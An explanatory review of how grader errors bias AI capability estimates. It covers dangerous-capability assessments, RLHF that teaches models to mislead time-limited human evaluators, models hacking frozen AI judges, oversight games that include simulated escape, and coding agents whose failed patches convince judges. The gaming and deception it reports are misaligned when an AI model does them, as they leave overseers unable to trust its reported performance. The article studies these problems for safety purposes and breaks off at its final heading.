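# Which way graders err as AI systems become more capable than they are

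## How a grader's mistakes bias an estimate of what an AI system can do

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI system could cause large-scale harm or help someone else cause it, for instance by developing a biological weapon. Companies that build advanced AI run these assessments before they release a model and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Anthropic describes its procedure in the system card, or safety document, released with its model Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). The company sets thresholds in advance. A model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic runs automated tests for this and also asks panels of experts to seek dangerous help from the model and rate what they get.

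Experts judge a weapon plan by reading it, because nobody will build the weapon to test it. Anthropic's experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. That is a wide spread, though some of it may come from differences between the scenarios, which the experts had produced themselves. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), agreed with the company that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but objected that the conclusion depends too heavily on subjective ratings from a small number of people, possibly fewer than ten.

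A grader decides whether an output succeeds. It can be a person, a language model acting as an AI judge, an answer key or a program that runs tests. A grader can accept a flawed output (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed outputs that the grader accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Most of what follows depends on the two rates having different denominators. One grader can easily make both errors. For example, Anthropic writes that the scoring of an automated biology test in its own portfolio may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work.

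### The hypothesis and the reasons for it

Under the hypothesis, false acceptances should outnumber false rejections while the system is near the grader's level, making the system look better than it is. As the capability gap (how much better the system is at the task than its grader) widens, false rejections should eventually outnumber false acceptances and make the system look worse than it is. If the same graders assessed increasingly capable systems year after year, their assessments would therefore overstate danger at first and later understate it.

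False acceptance can be expected when a system is near the grader's level, because a fairly good system makes mistakes that are hard to see. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had the same models judge the solutions without an answer key. Weak models' mistakes were easier to detect because they made surface errors such as contradicting themselves. Strong models made a mistake early on and then reasoned from it consistently, and the judges tended to accept the resulting wrong answer. The grader still recognises correct work from a system at this level, because it is the kind of work the grader might have done.

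Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* argues that graders will reject correct answers from systems far more capable than they are. He imagines evaluating chess programs from 1970 onwards by having grandmasters mark the moves. The method works for decades and then fails, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are no longer always the moves that win. Chess avoids this problem because programs can play each other, and no expert judgement is needed to see who won. Medicine often lacks such a check. An AI system that detects a cancer no radiologist can see will be marked wrong unless someone checks a year later which patients fell ill. If it recommends a treatment that doctors believe to be harmful, they will refuse to use it and so never learn whether it would have worked.

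Manheim's cases are thought experiments, so they provide no measured error rates. Zhou and colleagues observed a mechanism that would produce the effect. Their AI judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so a judge that made a mistake would reject a correct solution. In 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems, the judge's own working contained such a mistake.

However, a weak grader does not always err towards rejection. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had five models' answers to 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems marked by Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original AI judge, and by GPT-5 mini, a more capable one. Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 answers by GPT-5 on which the judges disagreed. Excluding cases where the dataset was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of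 these disagreements, mainly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. In one case it rejected a correct closed formula because the reference answer was an unsimplified sum. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, which fits the hypothesis, since GPT-5 mini rated Gemini 3 Pro the best of the five models. Yet on the same problems Omni-Judge scored Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 points higher than GPT-5 mini did.

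### Net bias and the crossover point

How the two errors combine is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the system's true success rate on a set of tasks, a the grader's false acceptance rate and r its false rejection rate. The grader accepts a share 1 − r of the correct outputs and a share a of the flawed ones, so the measured success rate is

(1 − r)p + a(1 − p).

Subtracting the true rate p leaves the net bias:

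a(1 − p) − rp.

Here a(1 − p) is the share of outputs that are flawed but accepted, and rp is the share that are correct but rejected. The two cancel when the true success rate p equals a/(a + r), the crossover point. The measured rate is too high when p is below this point and too low when p is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this threshold for AI judges and illustrates it with a judge that accepts 30% of flawed answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its crossover point is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. This judge would give the following results for three systems that each produce 100 outputs.

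| Correct outputs out of 100 | Correct outputs accepted | Flawed outputs accepted | Measured success rate | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 24 | 42% | +22 points |
| 75 | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75% | 0 |
| 95 | 85.5 | 1.5 | 87% | −8 points |

The bias changes sign even though the grader stays the same, because the mix of correct and flawed outputs changes. The weakest system produces 80 flawed outputs that the grader could wrongly accept, while the strongest produces only five. The sign would change even if superhuman work were no harder to recognise than other work.

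The bias is also limited. If the grader's error rates are constant, the net bias ranges from +a, for a system that always fails, to −r, for one that always succeeds, so a grader that rejects 10% of correct work can't understate a system by more than 10 points. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the classical result that constant error rates preserve the direction of a true difference between systems but shrink it by the factor 1 − a − r. That factor is 0.6 here, so the 20-point step from 75% to 95% is measured as 12 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the same equation applies when a judge picks the better of two answers, where p is how often people prefer the first.

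The crossover point depends on how lenient the grader is, which varies widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic graders, cites an AI judge that accepted 33.6% of flawed answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which puts its crossover point at about 67%. It also cites a grader that accepted only 2.0% of flawed answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a crossover point near 5%. That grader would underestimate almost any system worth testing, including systems far less capable than itself.

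The capability gap affects the formula only through p, and only if the tasks stay the same. If evaluators replace easy tasks with harder ones as systems improve, p may stay around 20% for years while the systems become far more capable than their graders. The mix of correct and incorrect answers alone would then keep making the estimate too high.

### When the error rates themselves change

The stronger claim is that a and r change as the capability gap grows. The next table uses invented numbers for the same three systems to compare the grader with constant error rates with one whose false acceptance rate rises and one whose false rejection rate rises.

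| True success rate | Measured: a = 30%, r = 10% throughout | Measured: a rises from 30% to 60% to 90%, r = 10% | Measured: a = 30%, r rises from 10% to 20% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 75% | 75% | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| 95% | 87% | 90% | 58.5% |

As the grader accepts a larger share of flawed outputs (a), the crossover from overestimating to underestimating moves to a higher true success rate. When a is 60%, the crossover is at about 86% instead of 75%, so the middle system, which the constant grader measured exactly, now scores 7.5 points too high. The crossover can't go above 1/(1 + r), its value when the grader accepts every flawed output. When r is 10%, that limit is about 91%, so a system that hardly ever fails still scores too low.

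As r rises, the crossover falls. At r = 20% it is 60%, and the middle system scores 7.5 points too low. The bottom right of the table matters more for safety. The strongest system measures 58.5%, below the 67.5% of the system it improves on, so anyone reading the scores would think the newer model had got worse. If a and r are constant and sum to less than 1, a stronger system always measures higher. Large understatement and scores that fall while ability rises both require r to grow. If a and r grow in proportion, the crossover stays the same, but the bias on either side of it grows.

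Zhou and colleagues provide evidence that the rates change with the strength of the system being graded. When Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, it caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a weak model but only 17% of those written by a strong one, so a rose from 32% to 83%. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. The results for r support the hypothesis less. Judges accepted correct answers slightly more often when a stronger system had written them, so r fell, if anything, though it rose with the difficulty of the problem.

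The capability gap can thus widen in two ways. Better systems on the same tasks raise a and delay the crossover, while harder tasks raise r and bring it sooner. But the comparison across systems provides little evidence about work far beyond a grader's ability. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues measured acceptance of correct answers only on problems that every model, including the weakest, had solved at least once. Answers to such problems are the kind a grader can follow.

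Distinguishing a change in composition (the mix of correct and flawed outputs) from a change in the grader's error rates requires outputs whose correctness was established without the grader. One then compares how often the grader accepts flawed outputs from a weaker and a stronger system, and how often it rejects their correct ones. If only the composition differs, these rates are the same for both systems. Li adds that the comparison must also hold the task fixed. A stronger system solves additional tasks, and if correct solutions to those are harder to recognise, its overall r (the rate at which the grader rejects its correct outputs) goes up even though the grader would treat any two systems alike on any given task. The decisive evidence therefore comes from comparing different systems' outputs on the same task with the same true outcome. Li ran this test on coding agents, whose work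 a program can check, and found that false acceptance rises with the agent's capability.

The flawed outputs also have to be the system's own. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of false acceptance as a property of each output, and points out that a grader may catch random errors very well but miss the ones a particular system tends to make. The 2.0% false acceptance rate cited above may not hold for a system's own errors, because it was measured on correct answers that someone had deliberately corrupted.

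The same caution applies to correcting a score afterwards. If a and r are known, the true rate is (measured rate − a)/(1 − a − r), a correction that Lee and colleagues credit to Rogan and Gladen (1978). For the strongest system in the worked example, this gives (0.87 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.95, which is the true rate. But if a and r were measured on last year's system and have changed since, the corrected score can be wrong.

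A grader can neither confirm nor refute some outputs. A scoring rule has to turn these undecided outputs into acceptances or rejections, and the choice of rule changes a and r even when the grader's understanding stays the same. Something similar already happens when an AI judge fails to return a usable verdict: Zhou and colleagues count half an acceptance, while Li retries once and then counts a rejection. Undecided outputs will presumably become common as systems become more capable than their graders, and the direction of the bias could then depend on a default that someone chose for convenience.

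### False alarms and false reassurance

On most tests an inflated score flatters the developer. On a test of dangerous capability it makes the system look more dangerous than it is. If that leads the assessors to conclude that the system has a dangerous capability it lacks, they have raised a false alarm, and the cost is restrictions or delay that nobody needed. An understated score can lead them to conclude that the system lacks a capability it has. That is false reassurance, and it may mean a release without the safeguards the system called for. (When the graded output is safety research the consequences swap, since there the inflated score is the comforting one.)

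Whether a biased score leads to a wrong conclusion depends on where the threshold lies. With a threshold of 80%, the strongest system in the worked example is still above it when the constant grader scores it at 87%, but below it when the grader whose false rejection rate has risen to 40% scores it at 58.5%. Real scores can be close to the threshold. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. If the lower score were overstated by two points, the correct score would be below 0.80. No single test settles whether a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether the model passes its capability threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and it applies the protections anyway.

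For novel weapons the company reached the opposite conclusion, that its models fall short of the threshold, and it relied heavily on low marks from graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes an exercise where teams used the model to write research plans and graders marked them. No plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agrees that the model probably does not cross the threshold, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of one that did. The marks may well be right, since the card also describes pervasive failures of judgement in the model's work, but graders might have given an equally low mark to a workable plan that they could not follow.

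## Graders whose approval is used to train the model

The worked examples so far assume that grading leaves the system unchanged. But developers also use graders' marks to train models, and then errors in the marks affect what the model produces next. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until the reward model scores its outputs highly. In a cheaper variant, an AI judge supplies the score.

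Training a model on graders' approval raises false acceptance because it favors errors the graders miss. An output with a missed flaw scores as well as a correct one, so training makes outputs like it more common, while outputs with flaws the graders notice score badly and become rarer. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

In the earlier worked example, the judge accepted 18 correct answers and 24 flawed ones from the weakest system. Training on those verdicts would reinforce more flawed answers than correct ones. The model may still improve if it can learn to solve the problems. If it can't, it can score well only by making mistakes that the judge misses.

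Choosing among a model's answers produces this effect even without training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026; not the Zhou and colleagues study above) had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let an AI judge pick its favourite. For a single program, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. For the favourite of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. One should expect roughly this result, because if a judge accepts 30% of flawed answers and its verdicts are independent, it has a 99.7% chance of accepting at least one of 16 flawed answers.

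The overstatement can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, since only wrong answers can be falsely accepted. Zhou tested this limit by training models on the verdicts of an AI judge. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, a model that had to answer without reasoning got about 20% right throughout training, while the share of its answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%. A version that could reason got 84% right before training, and the judge ended up overstating its accuracy by 9 points. On a set of factual questions, where accuracy was 89%, the judge understated it by 4 points. Training on approval therefore inflates scores most on tasks where the system usually fails.

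### Human graders with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) established the problem for human graders with an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two language models with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and had people judge answers to 250 questions from before and after the training. In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

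Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model built from ratings for that task and once with one built from general user preferences. For programming they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program. In all three cases, approval rose but true accuracy barely improved.

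| Task and reward | Change in human approval | False acceptance, before and after training | All grading errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of correct and flawed answers can't explain the increase. The flawed answers had become more convincing. Before training, the model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented quotations and statistics that the evaluators found persuasive. Its faulty programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and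 the programs often passed every test they wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs but still made more mistakes.

How far this applies to ordinary training is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500 before the model saw them. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what was left. The reward model never saw the passage. When they reran the original set-up with the general reward, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then gave the full passage to both the model being trained and the reward model, used a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy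 rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes the original researchers' reply that cutting text is common in training software and that real graders don't have time to check long documents either. The critics are right that cutting the text makes the question-answering result a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. But the result does show that when a model has almost no way of being right, approval can rise only through persuasion. The criticism applies less to the programming result. The code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, and the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults they found accounted for most of that effect. The critics didn't repeat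 the human study for either task.

### Small models and frozen judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied both the judge and the model, whereas Wen and colleagues didn't vary how good the graders were. The models were small enough to train dozens of times. They were two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was again GSM8K. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of eight problems. An AI judge read each problem and solution, without a reference answer, and its confidence that the final number was correct became the reward. Training then made a solution more likely if it scored above the average of the eight answers to that problem. The judge didn't learn during the experiment. At regular intervals Wang tested the model on 200 problems it had not trained on.

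The table gives the results for the 0.5B model, which got 33% of those problems right at the start. The second column shows how good the judge was before training, measured as the probability that it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one (50% would be guessing). Acceptance and accuracy were measured on the 200 held-out problems, and false acceptance on answers written during training.

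| Judge | Judge's quality at the start | Answers accepted, before and after | Correct after 150 steps | False acceptance, at the start and late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.0% | 68% → 100% | 9% | 45% → 99% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 75.9% | 62% → 100% | 2% | 43% → 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2% | 60% → 91% | 11% | 45% → 91% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 82.9% | 59% → 94% | 21% | 27% → 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 60% → 88% | 30% | 28% → 76% |
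| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.4% | 57% → 91% | 25% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5% | 47% → 58% | 33% | 16% → 47% |

Under the 3B Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, so the net bias grew from +24 points to +66. Someone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the model had improved a lot, when it had got slightly worse.

Wang also ran a control in which the reward came from the true answers. With this reward, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The 0.5B model gained 2.2 points, which can't be distinguished from zero, so it might not have improved in 150 steps under any reward. However, its collapse to 2% or 9% under the weakest judges was due to those judges, since it ended at 32% in the control.

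The judges accepted ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge, the best of the seven, scored this solution at 0.82 and accepted it. Like the other judges, it had to answer yes or no at once, with no room to check the sum. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, 127 used a wrong method, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread the problem. Nearly all were fluent and confident.

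### The capability gap and the judge's own quality

If false acceptance under training depends on the capability gap, graders should do worse as the system becomes more capable than they are. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that models exploit judges more when the judge is weaker than the model. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics against a frozen, smaller judge that could solve 67% of the problems. The model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, rose past it to a peak of about 73%, and then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's answers contained commentary written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

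When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the model learned to exploit it sooner. Weakening the judge both widens the capability gap between it and the model and lowers the judge's quality, so this result doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, provide the most explicit model of the gap. They describe oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it, and give each a rating like those of chess players. The guard's chance of winning is

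1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the guard's rating and H the opponent's. Equal players each win half the time, and a guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. These are ratings at the particular game. Engels and colleagues connect them to general ability by assuming that, between a floor and a ceiling, skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability, and they estimate separate lines for guards and opponents.

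"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tests oversight in four games played by language models: a party game with a hidden traitor (Mafia), a debate before a judge, the insertion of hidden faults into code, and a simulated escape from a company. It estimates that when the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability, oversight would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in debate, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape. These estimates already allow for a chain of progressively stronger overseers where that helps. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

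The gap in general ability determines the result only if guards and opponents gain equally from being more capable. Otherwise, a 400-point gap between two weak models gives different odds from the same gap between two strong ones. The gains were far from equal in these games. In the debates behind the main estimate and in the simulated escape, more capable guards did better, but more capable opponents did about as well as less capable ones. In the code game, stronger opponents won more often, but only because more of their hidden faults worked, not because the working faults were harder to spot. So even in the study that models oversight as a function of the gap, the results of two of the four games depended on the guard's own ability rather than the gap. The opponents were also following instructions to deceive, and none had trained against its guard.

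Wang tested whether the gap matters by comparing pairs of combinations for which the two explanations predict opposite results. In one pair, the 3B judge is further ahead of the 0.5B model than the 7B judge is of the 1.5B model, by both number of parameters and measured skill. If the gap is what matters, the 3B judge's false acceptance rate should take at least as long to rise. However, it rose halfway from its initial value to 100% in about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. The 3B judge also accepted a larger share of wrong answers by the end. A second pair gave the same result, at 19 steps and 37.

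Across all 12 combinations of judge and model, the judge's initial quality predicted how deeply it was fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap was −0.30, and its interval included zero. With only 12 combinations, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations, because the interval for the difference between the correlations just reaches zero. Neither measure clearly predicted how quickly the judges were fooled. Size alone was also a poor guide to a judge's quality. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training raised false acceptance by 37% of the largest possible increase with Qwen, 67% with Llama and 85% with OLMo.

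The judge's quality is also hard to separate from the gap. Wang measured quality on the answers of the model being judged, and all four judges paired with both models were worse at telling right from wrong in the larger model's answers. The 3B Qwen judge, for example, scored 84.4% on the 0.5B model's answers and 80.8% on the 1.5B model's. The measure therefore partly reflects how hard the model's mistakes are to see, which is one way we would expect a capability gap to do damage.

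Most of Wang's judges were stronger than the models they graded, which is a larger limitation because the hypothesis is about weaker graders. One combination had a judge smaller than the model (0.6 billion parameters against 1.5 billion) and showed no sign of a gap effect. But that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did (58.5% against 61%) and came from a different model family. The experiment also used only one task and two to four runs per combination.

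Wang's and Zhou's results do show that a system can fool a grader that outperforms it. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge was the same model as the one writing the answers. It could solve 93% of the problems when it worked them out itself, but it still came to accept 91% of wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the answer left false acceptance at 72% in a smaller test. Making it write down its own answer before comparing, which made it use the ability it already had, reduced the rate to 1.2%.

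Graders who compare answers with their own are less likely to accept wrong ones, but they also reject correct answers they couldn't have found, and they do so more often as the capability gap grows. For this reason, Zhou's judge rejected about 3% of correct answers to school arithmetic problems. A grader who could solve only a fifth of the problems a system gets right would reject the system's answers to the other four fifths.

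### Correct work that the grader rejects

None of these experiments was designed to measure false rejection, and most provide little evidence about it. Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that the judge initially passed 80% of correct answers, a false rejection rate of 20%, but doesn't report whether that rate changed later. If it stayed at 20%, the rise in false acceptance under the 3B Qwen judge would have moved the 0.5B model's crossover point from a true success rate of about 57% to about 81%.

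Zhou's published figures let us calculate how often each judge rejected correct answers. The judge that supplied the reward rejected about 4% of them both before and after training. A Llama judge that played no part in the training rejected 25% before and 35% after. Training on one grader's approval may make correct work less acceptable to another, but a single run with about 270 correct answers is weak evidence for this.

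A side experiment by Wen and colleagues gives a more direct hint. They rewarded their models for true correctness instead of approval and had people judge 160 questions. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, training had not improved the explanations, so evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. The study counted "unsure" as disapproval, so it recorded these undecided judgments as rejections, including some of correct answers.

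Training can also push a grader toward false rejection if it rewards a model for getting answers rejected. Kenton and colleagues slowed the exploitation of the judge by adding a critic, which was rewarded when the judge ruled against the answer. With a limit on the critic's length, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. In early trials without the limit, the critic grew wordy and persuaded the judge to reject the answer to almost every problem. A model of the kind being judged gets well over half its answers right, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct ones.

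All the correct answers in these studies were of a familiar kind: a number, a choice between two options, or a program for a textbook problem. None was correct for reasons the grader had never encountered. If graders reject work that is correct for unfamiliar reasons, training on their approval would probably make that work rarer, just as it does with errors they can see. A later test with the same graders might then record few false rejections, because the model had largely stopped producing the correct work they would reject.

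## AI judges grading 35 coding agents

The training experiments used small models and recorded little about correct work that graders reject. Li measured both errors on 35 finished coding agents, ranging from weak to strong. Each agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. All 35 use the same simple program, mini-SWE-agent, so they differ mainly in the model and its settings.

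The agents had attempted SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems (called issues) from open-source software projects. For each issue, an agent submits a patch, a proposed change to the code. The benchmark then runs the project's tests and counts the issue as resolved if they pass. On the 250 issues Li used, the weakest agent resolved 20.0% and the strongest 77.6%.

Three AI judges read each issue and patch and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. They couldn't run the code or see the tests or the steps the agent had taken. Experts who rate a weapon plan by reading it are in a similar position, except that the AI judges' verdicts can be compared with test results. The main results leave out a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, because it stopped returning verdicts partway through due to an outage.

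### Error rates and crossover points

Li calculated each judge's error rates separately for every agent. The table gives the median agent's rates and the crossover points calculated from them with the formula a/(a + r).

| Judge | Median false acceptance (range across agents) | Median false rejection | Implied crossover point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% (7.5–95.0%) | 9.6% | 87% |
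| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% (9.5–90.0%) | 13.1% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% (2.0–69.0%) | 22.2% | 64% |

If these medians held for every agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini would overstate all 35, since even the best agent's 77.6% is below both crossover points. GPT-6 Sol would overstate agents that resolve fewer than 64% of the issues and understate the rest, including the best agent by about 8 points. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that weak graders understate strong systems, because GPT-6 Sol, the only judge that would understate any agent, is probably the most capable of the three. Its crossover point is the lowest because it is stricter.

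But the error rates behind these medians vary widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. If its false acceptance rate for the best agent were 69%, with false rejection still at 22.2%, it would understate that agent's score by about 2 points instead of 8. A somewhat lower false rejection rate would remove the understatement. The crossover points in the table are therefore a poor guide to the strongest agents, because the error rates for those agents differ from the rates for the others.

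### False acceptance rises with capability

Strong agents fail mostly on hard issues, and the judges' false acceptance rates were 38 to 48 percentage points higher on issues that no other agent had resolved than on issues that all the others had resolved. Li therefore had to compare agents on the same issues.

For each patch that failed the tests, Li compared the judge's verdict with the share of other agents' failed patches for the same issue that the judge accepted. Li then averaged these differences for each agent over all the issues it failed. An agent with an average of +10 points has failed patches that are more convincing than other agents' failed patches for the same issues. Li did the same for patches that passed.

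The judges found the failures of stronger agents much more convincing. Li ranked the agents by the share of issues they resolved, and again by how often a judge accepted their failed patches compared with other agents' failed patches on the same issues. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.82 over the three judges, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

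Some agents submitted empty patches, which every judge rejected. Leaving these out lowers the average correlation only to 0.78. Li also shuffled the verdicts among agents 200 times, keeping the issue and the test result fixed, and never got a correlation nearly as strong.

The judges also accepted correct patches more often when a stronger agent had written them. But their acceptance of flawed patches rose faster, so they were worse at telling correct patches from flawed ones when the agent was stronger. Li measured this ability as the share of correct patches accepted minus the share of flawed patches accepted, again comparing agents on the same issues. That difference had an average rank correlation of −0.75 with the agents' success rates.

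This is strong support for the claim that false acceptance dominates while a system is near the grader's level. It also suggests that the problem doesn't stop there. GPT-5 mini was itself one of the models that powered the agents, and it resolved 62.4% of the issues with one version of mini-SWE-agent and 56.4% with another. The best agent therefore resolved 15 to 21 points more than GPT-5 mini did, and GPT-5 mini's false acceptance rate still rose with capability. (The comparison is rough, since GPT-5 mini could run code as an agent but not as a judge.)

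The same results count against the claim that false rejection becomes the main error as the gap widens, at least over this range. False rejection fell as agents became more capable. With a rising and r falling, the crossover point moves up. The study doesn't show what happens when agents are much further ahead of their judges, because even the best agent failed on more than a fifth of the issues, all of which human programmers had already fixed.

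### Overstatement grew from one version to the next

Li also chose 20 pairs of successive model versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, before seeing any verdicts. These pairs test fairly directly whether scores drift from overstatement towards understatement. The newer version resolved about 6 percentage points more of the issues on average. If the judges' error rates had stayed constant, the changed mix of correct and flawed patches would have lowered net bias by about 4 points.

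Instead, net bias rose by 2.8 points on average (95% interval 1.6 to 4.2). The judges' error rates shifted in the newer versions' favour, adding 6.8 points, which more than offset the effect of the change in the mix of patches. For example, the tests showed a 4-point improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, but the three judges put it at 10 to 16. So between these versions, the scores drifted opposite to the direction the hypothesis predicts for widening gaps.

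The judges still ranked the 35 agents roughly as the tests did. They were less reliable at telling whether a new version was better than the old one, which is what a developer usually needs to know. Each of the three judges assessed all 20 pairs, and in 8 of the 60 comparisons the judge's scores showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests could not confirm. Some of those improvements may be real, since 250 issues are too few to detect small differences.

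### A second group of agents

Li later repeated the main analysis with eight agents built on OpenHands, a different program for coding agents. These agents resolved 50% to 73% of the issues. The average correlation between an agent's capability and how often the judges accepted its failed patches was 0.94, and the correlation between capability and the judges' ability to tell correct patches from flawed ones was −0.94. The judges accepted failed patches from the four strongest agents 18 to 28 percentage points more often than those from the four weakest.

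So the pattern isn't limited to mini-SWE-agent. But Li acknowledges that this is only a partial replication, because the follow-up used the same issues and judges. If something about these 250 issues makes strong agents' failures look good, the pattern would appear again in the follow-up.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with other judges and other kinds of problem, which makes their result more independent support. They had a separate AI judge look for surface errors in the solutions, and it found fewer in the work of stronger models. Using a more capable judge helped little. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o had only a small advantage over the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the mistakes.

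The two studies agree less about the effect of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how hard a problem was and how often judges accepted wrong answers to it. Li found that judges accepted failed patches more often on hard issues, but the opposite for agents that carry out tasks on websites. So giving stronger systems harder tasks could raise or lower false acceptance, depending on the kind of task.

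### What might explain the pattern

Li's study is observational, and its agents differ not only in capability but also in settings, coding style, and the company and period their models come from. Stronger agents' failures are more convincing to these judges, but the study doesn't show that making a given agent more capable would make its failures more convincing. The mechanism that Zhou and colleagues describe makes that effect plausible.

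In the main study the judges saw only the patches, so persuasive descriptions can't be the cause. To test whether descriptions would raise false acceptance, Li ran a randomised experiment with 21 agents and 100 issues. The judge saw the patch alone, with the agent's own closing message, or with a message the agent had written about another issue. Adding the agent's own message changed false acceptance by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes is detectably different from zero.

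By contrast, the human evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues fell for invented quotations and one-sided arguments. But the models they were judging had been trained in a way that rewarded persuasion, and the evaluators had little to go on besides the models' arguments. A coding agent's summary adds less when the judge can read the code.

### Could the tests be wrong?

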